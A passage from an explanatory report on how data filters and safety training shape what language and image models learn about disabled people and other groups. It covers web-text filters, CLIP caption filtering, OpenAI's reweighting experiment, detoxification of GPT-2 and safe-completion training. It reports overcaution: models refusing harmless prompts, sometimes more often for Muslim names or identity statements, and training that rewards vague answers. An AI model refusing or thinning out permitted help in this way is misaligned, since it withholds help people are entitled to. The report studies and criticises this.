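The simple rules come from Gopher, a language model that Google DeepMind described in 2021. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, contain at least two of eight very common words such as "the" and "with", and not repeat itself too much. The ward post would pass easily. The length rule removed the most pages, 20% of the total. It could affect some disabled writers more than other people, because someone who types with an eye-tracker or a single switch may well write posts of only 40 words. Lucy and colleagues did not collect data to show whether this happens.

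Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on pages that the dialect model had confidently labelled as African American English or White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American English pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference, which is surprising because Wikipedia bears little resemblance to everyday speech in any dialect. Two things weaken this result. The researchers compared average scores and did not count how many pages would be removed at the thresholds developers use. Annotators had also confirmed fewer than a third of the model's labels in C4 at that level of confidence, so some of the low scores probably went to junk text.

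Another experiment avoided the labelling problem by using known sources of African American English. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations than tweets or hip hop lyrics. This is encouraging, but few such transcripts exist online for the filters to keep.

Quality filters are also poor at removing abuse. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers flagged as harmful. A developer who relies on this filter for safety could remove the ward post but keep an insult about its author.

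### What is known about health and disability pages

None of these studies measured disability. The closest evidence concerns health. The Gopher rules removed 21% of pages from both medical sites and sites about mental health and care, compared with about 28% across all sites and 47% for women's fashion. Of the hundreds of occupations and social roles that Lucy and colleagues compared, counsellors lost the smallest share of their pages, at 16%, and psychotherapists lost 17%.

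Those figures cover clinics and therapists more than patients. A therapist's site has "mental" and "care" on its "about" page, so it falls into the mental health cluster. A patient who blogs about a ward, her dog and her allotment probably falls into the blogging cluster, where the reference-based filters are less predictable. If filters keep the therapist's page more reliably than the patient's, a model will learn about psychiatric wards mainly from people who work on them. The data so far do not show whether this happens, because *AboutMe* has no category for patients or disabled people.

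Blocklists are a greater concern. Dodge and colleagues found clusters of medical and health pages among the documents that Shutterstock's list had removed, although they did not report what share of all health pages that was. C4 leaves out any page that contains the word "sex", including pages that give advice on sex after a spinal injury or where an autistic woman explains what she wishes her sex education had covered. The versions of C4 with and without the list applied are both public, so it would be fairly easy to count the removed pages that mention deafness, wheelchairs or schizophrenia.

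Removal isn't always a loss to the writer, however. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather not have their work used for training at all. The woman who wrote the ward post might be relieved that a filter had dropped it. But a filter that drops it for containing "sex" works regardless of her wishes, and would have kept a post she wanted left out if it contained no blocked words.

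### From missing pages to the finished model

A language model learns by repeatedly guessing the next token in a text. Pages about life on a psychiatric ward give it practice at predicting what patients say. With fewer such pages, it should be worse at understanding a patient's message and at writing a believable patient. Dodge and colleagues make this argument about minorities in general. They state it as a direct consequence of filtering, but they did not test it by training models with and without the list. Lucy, Stranisci and Hardmeier, and Deas and their colleagues didn't train models to test it either.

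Other researchers have tested parts of the argument. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite work by Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that removing toxic text from training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. The same filtering also made models less likely to produce unsafe text, which gives developers a reason to do it. According to Lucy and colleagues, Gao (2021) showed that discarding too much data with the Pile's quality filter can make a model worse at some tasks. Stranisci and colleagues cite Rathi and Radford (2026) for the claim that filtering out medical text reduces a model's medical abilities. These findings are good evidence that a model gets worse at handling material left out of its training data, but they don't show how much worse it becomes for a particular group when a filter accidentally removes some of that group's pages.

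Some evidence links slanted text with slanted answers. Dodge and colleagues asked UnifiedQA, a model built on T5, 294,000 questions, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good things and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The researchers noted that they had not shown that the slanted text caused the slanted answers. The result also concerns what the dataset contains, and filtering may not have contributed to the slant.

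The strongest objection to the argument is that modern datasets are enormous. If 0.03% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens is in African American English, that is still 3 billion tokens, more than anybody could read in a lifetime. A model may need only a small fraction of that to learn the dialect. The same could be true of accounts of psychiatric care, which are not especially rare online.

But a large amount of text can still give a distorted picture. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that 51% of the texts in C4 that did contain features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be by a human, and others were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. At least 12% of the documents that the dialect model had picked out of C4 shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. More text of this kind would teach a model an imitation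 of the dialect. For disability, the equivalent might be a dataset with plenty of clinical leaflets and crime reports about mentally ill people but few posts by the people themselves. That would fit the associations with "guns" and "police" that Hutchinson and colleagues found in online comments, but nobody has shown that filters make the balance worse.

### Which filters developers still use

Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, covering models released up to about the end of 2024, and found all three kinds of filter in use. The developers of T5, Falcon and Gemma used word lists or similar rules. Gemma's developers also used a toxicity classifier, as did those of Qwen and of OLMo, the model trained on Dolma. The data for several models, including GPT-3 and Gopher, went through a quality filter. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and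 Grok-2 did not mention filtering for harmful text, but the companies may have done it without disclosing it.

Open datasets are easier to compare. Deas and colleagues used the same imperfect dialect model to estimate how much African American English 12 of them contained. RedPajama-v2, which comes with quality scores but leaves most of the filtering to its users, had the most, at about 0.18% of documents. Dolma and RefinedWeb, the dataset behind Falcon, each had 0.12%, and FineWeb had 0.03%. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only FineWeb's highly educational pages, had 0.0009%, roughly 200 times less than RedPajama-v2. RedPajama-v2 and FineWeb-Edu both come from Common Crawl, so most of the difference between them must be due to what the developers chose to keep. FineWeb-Edu's developers wanted text similar to textbooks and may consider this loss acceptable.

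C4's filtering also affects several newer datasets that include it. Their C4 portions lack the pages removed using Shutterstock's list, though some of those pages may return through other copies of Common Crawl. Shutterstock's list is no longer maintained. Its unofficial successor, *LDNOOBW V2*, merges many such lists into one with more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its compiler is still asking native speakers to check them.

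## Removing images before an image generator is trained

OpenAI trained image generators to test the effect of filtering, which most researchers who studied text filters did not do with their models. It trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the images that remained after applying the filters it had built for DALL·E 2. OpenAI wanted to check that the filtered model produced less sexual and violent material, and it generally did. But filtering also changed which people the model drew. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered one produced almost only men.

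### Why the filters removed more women

Most of the 5% of images that these filters removed were within policy, although OpenAI had tried to limit such mistakes. It first trained each classifier on a few hundred labelled examples, then set the threshold to catch nearly every violating image, which meant flagging many harmless ones too. People then labelled the flagged images so that the classifier could learn from its false positives. To find violations the classifier was missing, OpenAI searched the dataset for images similar to the violating ones it tended to wrongly let through.

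OpenAI suggests two reasons why filtering removed more images of women than of men. The dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. Only the second would count as over-filtering, and OpenAI did not work out how much each cause contributed.

OpenAI measured the overall effect by counting words in captions. After filtering, "woman" appeared 14% less often and "man" 6% less often. If the two words had been equally common at first, about 91 captions with "woman" would remain for every 100 with "man". This imbalance seems too small to explain the results for chief executives. Perhaps the filters removed some kinds of pictures of women more often than others, or the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data. OpenAI does not report how many captions mentioned chief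 executives.

The keywords that OpenAI names are "parent", "woman", "kid" and "man", none of which relates to disability. But some photographs of disabled people seem likely to trigger these filters. A healed amputation could look like an injury, and a picture of how to fit a stoma bag has to show bare skin. OpenAI lists nudity in a medical context among the outputs that broke its rules in early versions of DALL·E 3, so some medical pictures are evidently close to what those rules prohibit.

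### Making the remaining images count for more

OpenAI gave the remaining images more weight in training instead of restoring the ones it had removed. The training software calculates a loss for each image, which measures the model's error, and adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Doubling an image's loss has roughly the same effect as showing the model that image twice.

In OpenAI's example, a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats from a dataset that is half dogs and half cats. If the dataset starts with 100 images of each, 25 dogs and 50 cats remain, so the model would learn to draw twice as many cats as dogs. Doubling the training loss for each remaining dog image restores the balance.

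Nobody could list every category in a real dataset, so OpenAI trained a second classifier to find the imbalances. It showed this classifier equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and the classifier estimated which dataset each came from. The estimate gives the image's weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, and therefore a 0.2 probability of coming from the filtered one, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each one that remains after filtering counts four times.

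The formula also gives the right answer for the cats and dogs. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so an ideal classifier would give a dog a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6 and a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Cats make up 2/3 of the filtered data, so each cat gets a weight of 0.75, half that of a dog.

The repair worked well for women. After OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's on the examples where OpenAI had found bias. In the weighted captions, the changes in how often "woman" and "man" appeared shrank to about 1% in either direction.

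Women still had millions of pictures in the data, though. For a rarer subject, the weight needed depends on how much the filter took:

| Share of one kind of image removed | Survivors out of 1,000 | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 |
| 75% | 250 | 4 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | no weight works |

The repair can't work in the last row because no pictures are left to weight, but it would fail well before that point. With a weight of 100, the model would in effect train on the same ten pictures over and over, and OpenAI found that its earlier models tended to copy training images that had many near-duplicates.

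The images that remain after filtering may also be atypical. If a filter removed photographs of bare stumps but kept those of people wearing artificial limbs, reweighting would teach the model to draw more artificial limbs. OpenAI also kept the second classifier weak so that it would learn broad categories rather than relearn the filter. Such a classifier may not distinguish a picture of a woman with one arm from other pictures of women, and so may give it an ordinary weight.

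For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against drawing women. In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female. This result can't be credited to the filters alone, because too much else had changed between DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3.

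### Filtering by how well a caption fits

Developers of open image datasets discard far more than 5%. Their captions usually come from alt text, the short description a website attaches to a picture, mainly for people who use screen readers. Much alt text is missing or useless, so developers check it with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how closely a caption matches an image, and discard pairs that score below a threshold. LAION, whose datasets were used to train Stable Diffusion, did this, as did the team behind the DataComp benchmark.

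Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated the filtering on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool, using the threshold that keeps the best-matching 30%. They looked for identity words in captions and used software to guess the gender and race of people in pictures with a single face.

| Captions or images | Share kept |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| Captions in English | 48% |
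| Captions with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Faces classed as male | 28% |
| Faces classed as female | 25% |
| Faces classed as Black and male | 35% |
| Faces classed as Black and female | 29% |

CLIP discarded captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" much more often than captions with other identity words. Dodge and colleagues had found the same pattern with a list of banned words, but CLIP only measures whether a caption matches its picture and isn't designed to detect offensive content.

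The filter's gender gap for faces is small, but it adds to an existing imbalance. By a second method of guessing gender, the pool had 42.1% more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of groups that were already scarce. Race fits this pattern less closely. About two thirds of the faces were classed as White, yet the filter kept a smaller share of them than of Black or Latino faces. It kept the smallest share of Asian faces.

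None of these figures is an error rate, because a filter should remove pairs with meaningless captions. Some groups may also appear more often on websites with poor alt text. The identity words come from a list by Dodge and colleagues that has no disability terms.

CLIP may still discard some good pictures of disabled people. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) asked 25 versions of CLIP to pick the right name for an object from 20 options. On average, the versions chose correctly 58.9% of the time for everyday objects but 41.8% for objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 50.9% and 25.8%. If CLIP doesn't recognise a Braille note-taker, it will probably give a low score to a picture of one, even if the caption is accurate. The researchers tested recognition,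 not filtering, so the number of such pictures that CLIP discards is unknown.

CLIP may also affect which pictures of disability remain in the training data. Hong and colleagues found that stock photograph websites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. The filter is likely to keep a posed picture captioned "disabled man in wheelchair" and to remove a wheelchair user's own holiday photograph captioned "finally made it!"

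### What image generators draw

Disabled people who have tried these models report seeing many wheelchairs. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) describes eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. Participants found that the models repeatedly reduced each disability to a stereotype. People in the pictures tended to look sad, lonely or inactive, and the equipment was sometimes more prominent than the person. Participants had to reword their prompts to get enough variety, and they suggested that systems show several different pictures for each prompt. However, rewording may not help much. *Toward Community-Led Evaluations* (Bennett, Kane and Harrington, 2025) had 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or access needs write and edit their own prompts, and found this largely ineffective.

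Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, put a number on the wheelchair habit. They had Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 each draw 100 pictures of "a person with a disability" and 100 each of a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the general pictures were to each specific set, with 1 meaning identical:

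| General pictures compared with | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blindness | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Deafness | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Both models represented "disability" mainly as limited mobility, though DALL·E 3 did so less strongly. This is partly understandable, because many disabilities are invisible and therefore hard to show in a photograph.

The image generators also portrayed psychiatric conditions more negatively than other disabilities. Three raters, none of them disabled, compared pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder with pictures of people with physical or sensory disabilities. They judged the psychiatric picture more negative in 46 of 48 comparisons for Stable Diffusion XL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3. Some gloom is to be expected in a picture of depression, but DALL·E 3 also tended to place people alone in dark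 rooms. When the raters compared the two models' psychiatric pictures directly, they judged DALL·E 3's more negative in 66 of 93 cases. Automatic scoring had given the opposite result, apparently because the software gave more weight to faces than to surroundings.

These differences may not be effects of filtering. OpenAI filters its data more heavily than the makers of Stable Diffusion do, but the two models also differ in almost every other way. For example, OpenAI uses a language model to add detail to short prompts for DALL·E 3, which could explain the dark rooms.

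Newer models show the same patterns. For *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) generated 119,680 images with 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini and Google's Nano Banana. In every model, prompts for a "disabled" or "mobility impaired" person mostly produced wheelchairs, and prompts for a blind person often produced a blindfold. Older white women appeared 11 times as often when the prompt said "disabled" as when it mentioned no disability, while young white women appeared about a third as often. Disability becomes more common with age, but probably not by enough to explain this difference. Software labelled all the images, no disabled people checked the labels, and the prompts left out psychiatric and intellectual disabilities.

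These results suggest that filters did not remove most pictures of disabled people. The models draw wheelchairs constantly, which they would struggle to do without such pictures in their training data. But their output lacks variety, including less familiar bodies and equipment. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026), two disability experts at Microsoft reviewed images from 662 prompts and found the most defects in pictures of people with dwarfism and of blind and partially sighted people.

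### Telling scarce data from filtered data

In the summer of 2025 Jess Smith, a former Australian Paralympic swimmer whose left arm ends below the elbow, asked ChatGPT to improve her headshot. She uploaded a full-length photograph and described her arm precisely. ChatGPT did not block her prompt, but it kept giving her two arms, or one arm and a metal prosthesis, according to the BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me* (2025). When Smith asked why it couldn't draw her, it replied that it did not have enough data. In early October, after the BBC asked about the problem, she tried again and got an accurate picture.

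ChatGPT's answer is poor evidence because a chatbot cannot inspect the data behind an image model, but the answer may well be right. Photographs of women with one arm are rare online, and a model could draw them badly even if no filter had removed any. OpenAI told the BBC that it had made "meaningful improvements" and was adding more diverse examples and refining its post-training, the adjustments a developer makes after the main training. OpenAI did not say what had fixed Smith's picture, and new examples would fill a gap in the training data whatever had caused it.

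The fault may also lie in post-training. Smith, in *When AI Erased My Disability*, blames the assumption that everyone wants to "improve" their image. That fits the experience of Naomi Bowman, who has sight in one eye. She asked ChatGPT only to blur the background of a photograph, but it also evened out her eyes. ChatGPT did not need to invent a face, because hers was in the photograph she uploaded. Thieme and colleagues add that common automatic measures of image quality often give low scores to accurate pictures of assistive equipment and high scores to wrong ones, such as a Braille display drawn as paper. A developer who tuned a model with such measures could make it worse at drawing disability without removing any images.

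Thieme and colleagues give both scarcity and filtering as causes, but the best available count cannot show how much each contributes. Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B and found that objects used by blind people were mentioned 16 to 17 times less often than everyday objects, after adjusting for the number of search terms. All three datasets had already gone through CLIP filtering, so the missing captions may never have existed or CLIP may have discarded them. The two causes also make each other worse. A model that loses half its pictures of dogs still has millions to learn from, but if only 400 pictures show a particular limb difference, losing 200 could matter a great deal.

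OpenAI's experiment with GLIDE is a good basis for a test to separate these possible causes. A developer would train one model on unfiltered data, one on filtered data, and one on data with the same number of images removed at random, to control for the smaller dataset. Each model would generate pictures of people with limb differences, dwarfism or guide canes, and disabled people would judge the pictures without knowing which model had made them. Filtering would be the main cause if only the model trained on filtered data did badly, but not if all three did equally badly. OpenAI had two of these three models in 2022, but its post mentions no prompts about disability.

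Counting captions would take far fewer resources. DataComp includes its pool as it stood before CLIP filtering, so a researcher could check whether pairs with "amputee" or "guide cane" in the caption pass the filter at the usual rate of 30%. Someone would then have to check how many of the discarded pairs had accurate captions. Even this would miss some losses, because the pool already excludes images and captions that DataComp's filters flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe.

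## Training models to avoid or refuse sensitive subjects

Filtering the data limits what a model can learn. Developers can also train a model further after it has learned, so that it avoids certain subjects or refuses requests about them. This avoidance is harder to inspect than a blocklist because it is usually stored in the same numerical parameters that produce the model's ordinary answers.

### Early attempts to detoxify GPT-2

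Researchers called the first methods detoxification. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four of them on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that continues a piece of text:

- DAPT trains the model further on harmless comments, so that it forgets abusive language.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes.
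- GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on harmless comments.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a toxicity classifier scores lowest.

All four relied on comments from the Jigsaw competition that Hutchinson and colleagues had studied. Any bias in the raters' labels, including any against mentions of mental illness, could therefore pass into the detoxified model.

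Xu and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to the tokens people actually wrote. With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". This means the typical probability assigned to each token fell by about half in the first group and by more than three quarters in the second. The researchers pooled all the identity words, so the figure doesn't show the effect on text about disability alone.

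Stronger detoxification widened the performance gap between African American English and White-aligned English. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in each dialect. Ordinary GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the African American English versions. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. Few developers would use a setting that extreme, but the gap also grew with the other methods.

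Human raters noticed the difference too. The models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and crowdworkers compared the results with ordinary GPT-2's. All four methods made the text less toxic but also less relevant, especially when the tweet was in African American English. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance only half as often for these tweets as for White-aligned ones.

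Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind ran a test that most studies of web filtering lack. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), they trained one model on C4 and others on versions of C4 without the pages that Perspective scored above a threshold. The model trained on all of C4 predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well. Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more so for women. It also worsened predictions more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. Predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. This is good evidence that the filtering caused the gaps, at least for gender and ethnicity. The researchers didn't measure the effect on text about disability.

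They also found that further detoxification eventually becomes hard to justify. After the strongest treatments, Perspective still scored some continuations above 0.75, but human raters judged most of these harmless. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering these scores further would increasingly train the model not to mention gay people.

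A filter that acts on finished text can cause this kind of harm with little change in perplexity. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter lets any text of *n* tokens through with a probability of at least ε, the average loss per token rises by no more than ln(1/ε) / *n*. For a text of 100 tokens and an ε of 1%, that limit is about 0.046, so a filter could block 99% of harmless paragraphs about wheelchairs and raise the model's perplexity by less than 5%.

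### What preference ratings teach

Developers mostly use ratings to teach chat models to avoid sensitive subjects. They generate two answers to the same request, and a person, or another model following written rules, picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. If raters consistently prefer "I can't help with that" when somebody asks how to make a bomb, the model learns to refuse such requests.

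The ratings can also reward a model for useless answers. In 2022 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released a large collection of ratings, which Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). For the part meant to teach harmlessness, workers were given no definition of harm. They tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then compared two replies. The auditors read about 4,200 of the conversations that workers had preferred. The model refused properly or explained the problem in only 11.8% of them. In 43.7%, even the preferred answer was harmful. In the remaining 44.5%, the answer was harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or not understanding it.

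In the collection, "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appeared more often in the conversations about harm, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the ordinary requests for help. A model trained on this collection could learn to refuse requests containing the word "Muslim", much as Jigsaw's early classifier learned to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse.

To test this, the auditors trained three small, older models on the ratings and gave them XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused:

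| Model | Trained on helpfulness ratings only | Trained on all ratings | Trained on all ratings except those with identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |

Safety ratings caused the refusals. Dropping the examples with identity terms reduced these refusals in two of the three models, but it also made all three refuse fewer unsafe prompts. In GPT-2 Large, the refusal rate for unsafe prompts fell from 61% to 49%.

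The auditors then inserted 50 identity terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 Large, trained on all the ratings, refused 92% of harmless prompts containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "Hispanic", but only 20% of those containing "older". Prompts about discrimination probably lead to more refusals than ordinary mentions of a group would. The count also overstates refusals, because it relied on phrases such as "I'm sorry" and so included replies in which the model failed to interpret the prompt. The terms included "blind" and "deaf", but the paper's discussion of the results highlights ethnicity and age.

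### Harmless questions that look dangerous

One of XSTest's harmless prompts is about how to "kill a Python process", meaning stop a computer program. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, declined to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". Its safety training had presumably paired "kill" with refusal far more often than with an ordinary answer. XSTest also includes figures of speech, historical events and questions about discrimination against imaginary groups.

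*OR-Bench* (2024) generates such prompts automatically, in much larger numbers. It counts a reply as over-refusal when the model withholds help although a safe and plausible answer exists. For instance, a model should answer a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The test has about 80,000 harmless prompts, sorted by the danger they resemble, such as violence, self-harm or hate. They are not sorted by social group, so an overall score cannot show whether a model refuses more questions about disability.

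Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 openly available models on OR-Bench and other tests. One was ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 groups, including people with mental and physical disabilities. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. Some of the results were:

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmless ToxiGen prompts refused | Harmful OR-Bench prompts answered harmfully |
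|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 17.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 0.9% | 29.7% |

Qwen 2.5 rarely refused harmless prompts and almost never gave harmful answers, so a model can be safe without refusing many harmless prompts. Across all the models, the rates of these two errors were almost uncorrelated. Llama 3.3 also refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama 3, although it is also much larger.

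In every model tested except Llama 2, harmless statements about social groups triggered more refusals than harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When someone wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 refused to respond and warned about discriminatory content instead. ToxiGen's prompts are mostly statements, not questions, so a refusal often withholds little information, but refusing still implies that the statement is a problem. None of these models is among the most capable available now, and the audit left out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

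### Refusals by identity and disability

Few published tests break over-refusal down by group, and hardly any report a figure for disability. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Llama 3.1 refused harmless ToxiGen prompts most often when they were about Jewish people (16.3%) and Latinos (11.5%), so its rates for mental and physical disability must have been lower than 11.5%.

An earlier study of Llama 2 tested names instead of identity terms. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) asked three versions of the model to complete harmless sentences about people with names typical of different groups. The largest version refused 40% of the time for Muslim names and 26% for White American names, while the smallest refused 22% of the time for Muslim names and 2% for White American names. Some refusals were insulting. Asked what Mohammed had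 signed his children up for, the model responded that it could not suggest violent activities, but it suggested an art class for John's children. A toxicity classifier rated all the replies harmless because their tone was polite. The researchers left out disability because it cannot be inferred from a name.

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared how often models refused requests for jokes, including jokes by and about blind people. Models refused less often when the prompt said that the joke's teller was blind (a change of −15.6%). DeepSeek refused more often when an able-bodied person was joking about a blind person (+12.5%). The results show that stating a disability can make a model more permissive, which the paper criticises as treating blind people as weak. They do not measure over-refusal, since some of the jokes may have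 deserved a refusal.

Models also refuse harmful requests about some groups more often than others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three models to write abuse about 41 groups, none of them disabled people. The models generally refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, and more often for Mexicans than for Canadians. All the requests should have been refused, so the result doesn't measure over-refusal. But it suggests that safety training makes models more likely to refuse when a request names certain groups, which could lead them to refuse harmless requests about those groups too.

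### Judging the answer instead of the request

Before OpenAI changed its approach in 2025, it trained its models to either answer or refuse each request, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Whether a model refused depended heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a substance used in fireworks, but refused when the same question began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

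Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to answer in full, give general guidance without risky details, or refuse and suggest alternatives. Then, during reinforcement learning, one scoring model rates how well an answer follows the safety policy (*s*) and another rates how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

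reward = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores for a borderline question show the effect:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| General answer without risky details | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Full answer with dangerous details | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A bare refusal earns little even though it is perfectly safe, so the model has a reason to avoid refusing harmless questions.

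OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to safety. Safe-completion training raised helpfulness by a small but significant amount on harmless prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from the same pool, human reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%, with similar safety ratings.

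OpenAI reported these results as helpfulness scores, which are hard to convert into a rate of over-refusal. On its scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a full answer scores 4, so cutting wrongful refusals from 5% to 2% of harmless prompts would raise the average score by at most 0.09. A small gain could reflect a large fall in over-refusal, or only better answers to questions that the old model also answered. The results cover categories such as hate and erotic content but not social groups, so they don't show whether disabled people benefited.

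Other developers may keep refusals but improve their wording. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses, so wrongful refusals become more useful but no less common.

### Answers that leave something out

Safe completions can also turn a wrongful refusal into a vague answer. Suppose a woman with a spinal injury asks for practical advice about sex, and the scoring model wrongly classifies a frank, detailed answer as a partial breach of the rules on erotic content. If it gives that answer a safety score of 0.6 and full marks for helpfulness, the reward is 0.6. A bland paragraph advising her to communicate with her partner and see a doctor might get a reward of 0.7, so training would favour it.

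A user who receives a bland answer is worse placed to object than one who receives a refusal, because she has no reason to suspect that a fuller answer was possible. A refusal is visible, and it may include a reason that the user can dispute. Firefly's message to the wheelchair user who wanted a sticker did not name the forbidden word, but it did show that the system had removed something. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusal styles that range from unexplained denials to replies that give reasons, suggest alternatives or criticise the request. *VISTA* (2026) also counts blank replies among the ways in which models that interpret images refused questions about people.

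People nonetheless tend to prefer a partial answer to an outright refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research in which users disliked unexplained refusals more than answers that gave safe general information and withheld dangerous details. Abrupt refusals can also hurt. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), some people who used chatbots for mental health support felt insulted when a system misread their request. The preference for partial answers makes sense when the withheld details are dangerous, but it is a poor guide when they are harmless, because users can't complain about an omission they don't know about.

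Over-refusal tests have the same weakness. Al Hasan and Biswas told their judge to count evasive replies as refusals, but it would probably still rate a thin answer that stays on the subject as harmless and helpful. Finding such answers requires comparing replies to similar questions. *AccessEval* (2025) compared replies to queries with and without a mention of disability. By its automatic scoring, the quality of answers dropped by more than 42% when the query mentioned a mobility impairment, and answers about hearing impairments were over 67% more negative in sentiment. Safety training may have contributed, but the models may also have known less about living with those impairments. Running the same queries on a model before and after its safety training would help separate the two explanations.

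## Blocking prompts and screening outputs

Besides training a model to refuse, developers can block prompts and screen answers with separate filters. The simplest filter is a list of banned words.

### Banned words in image generators

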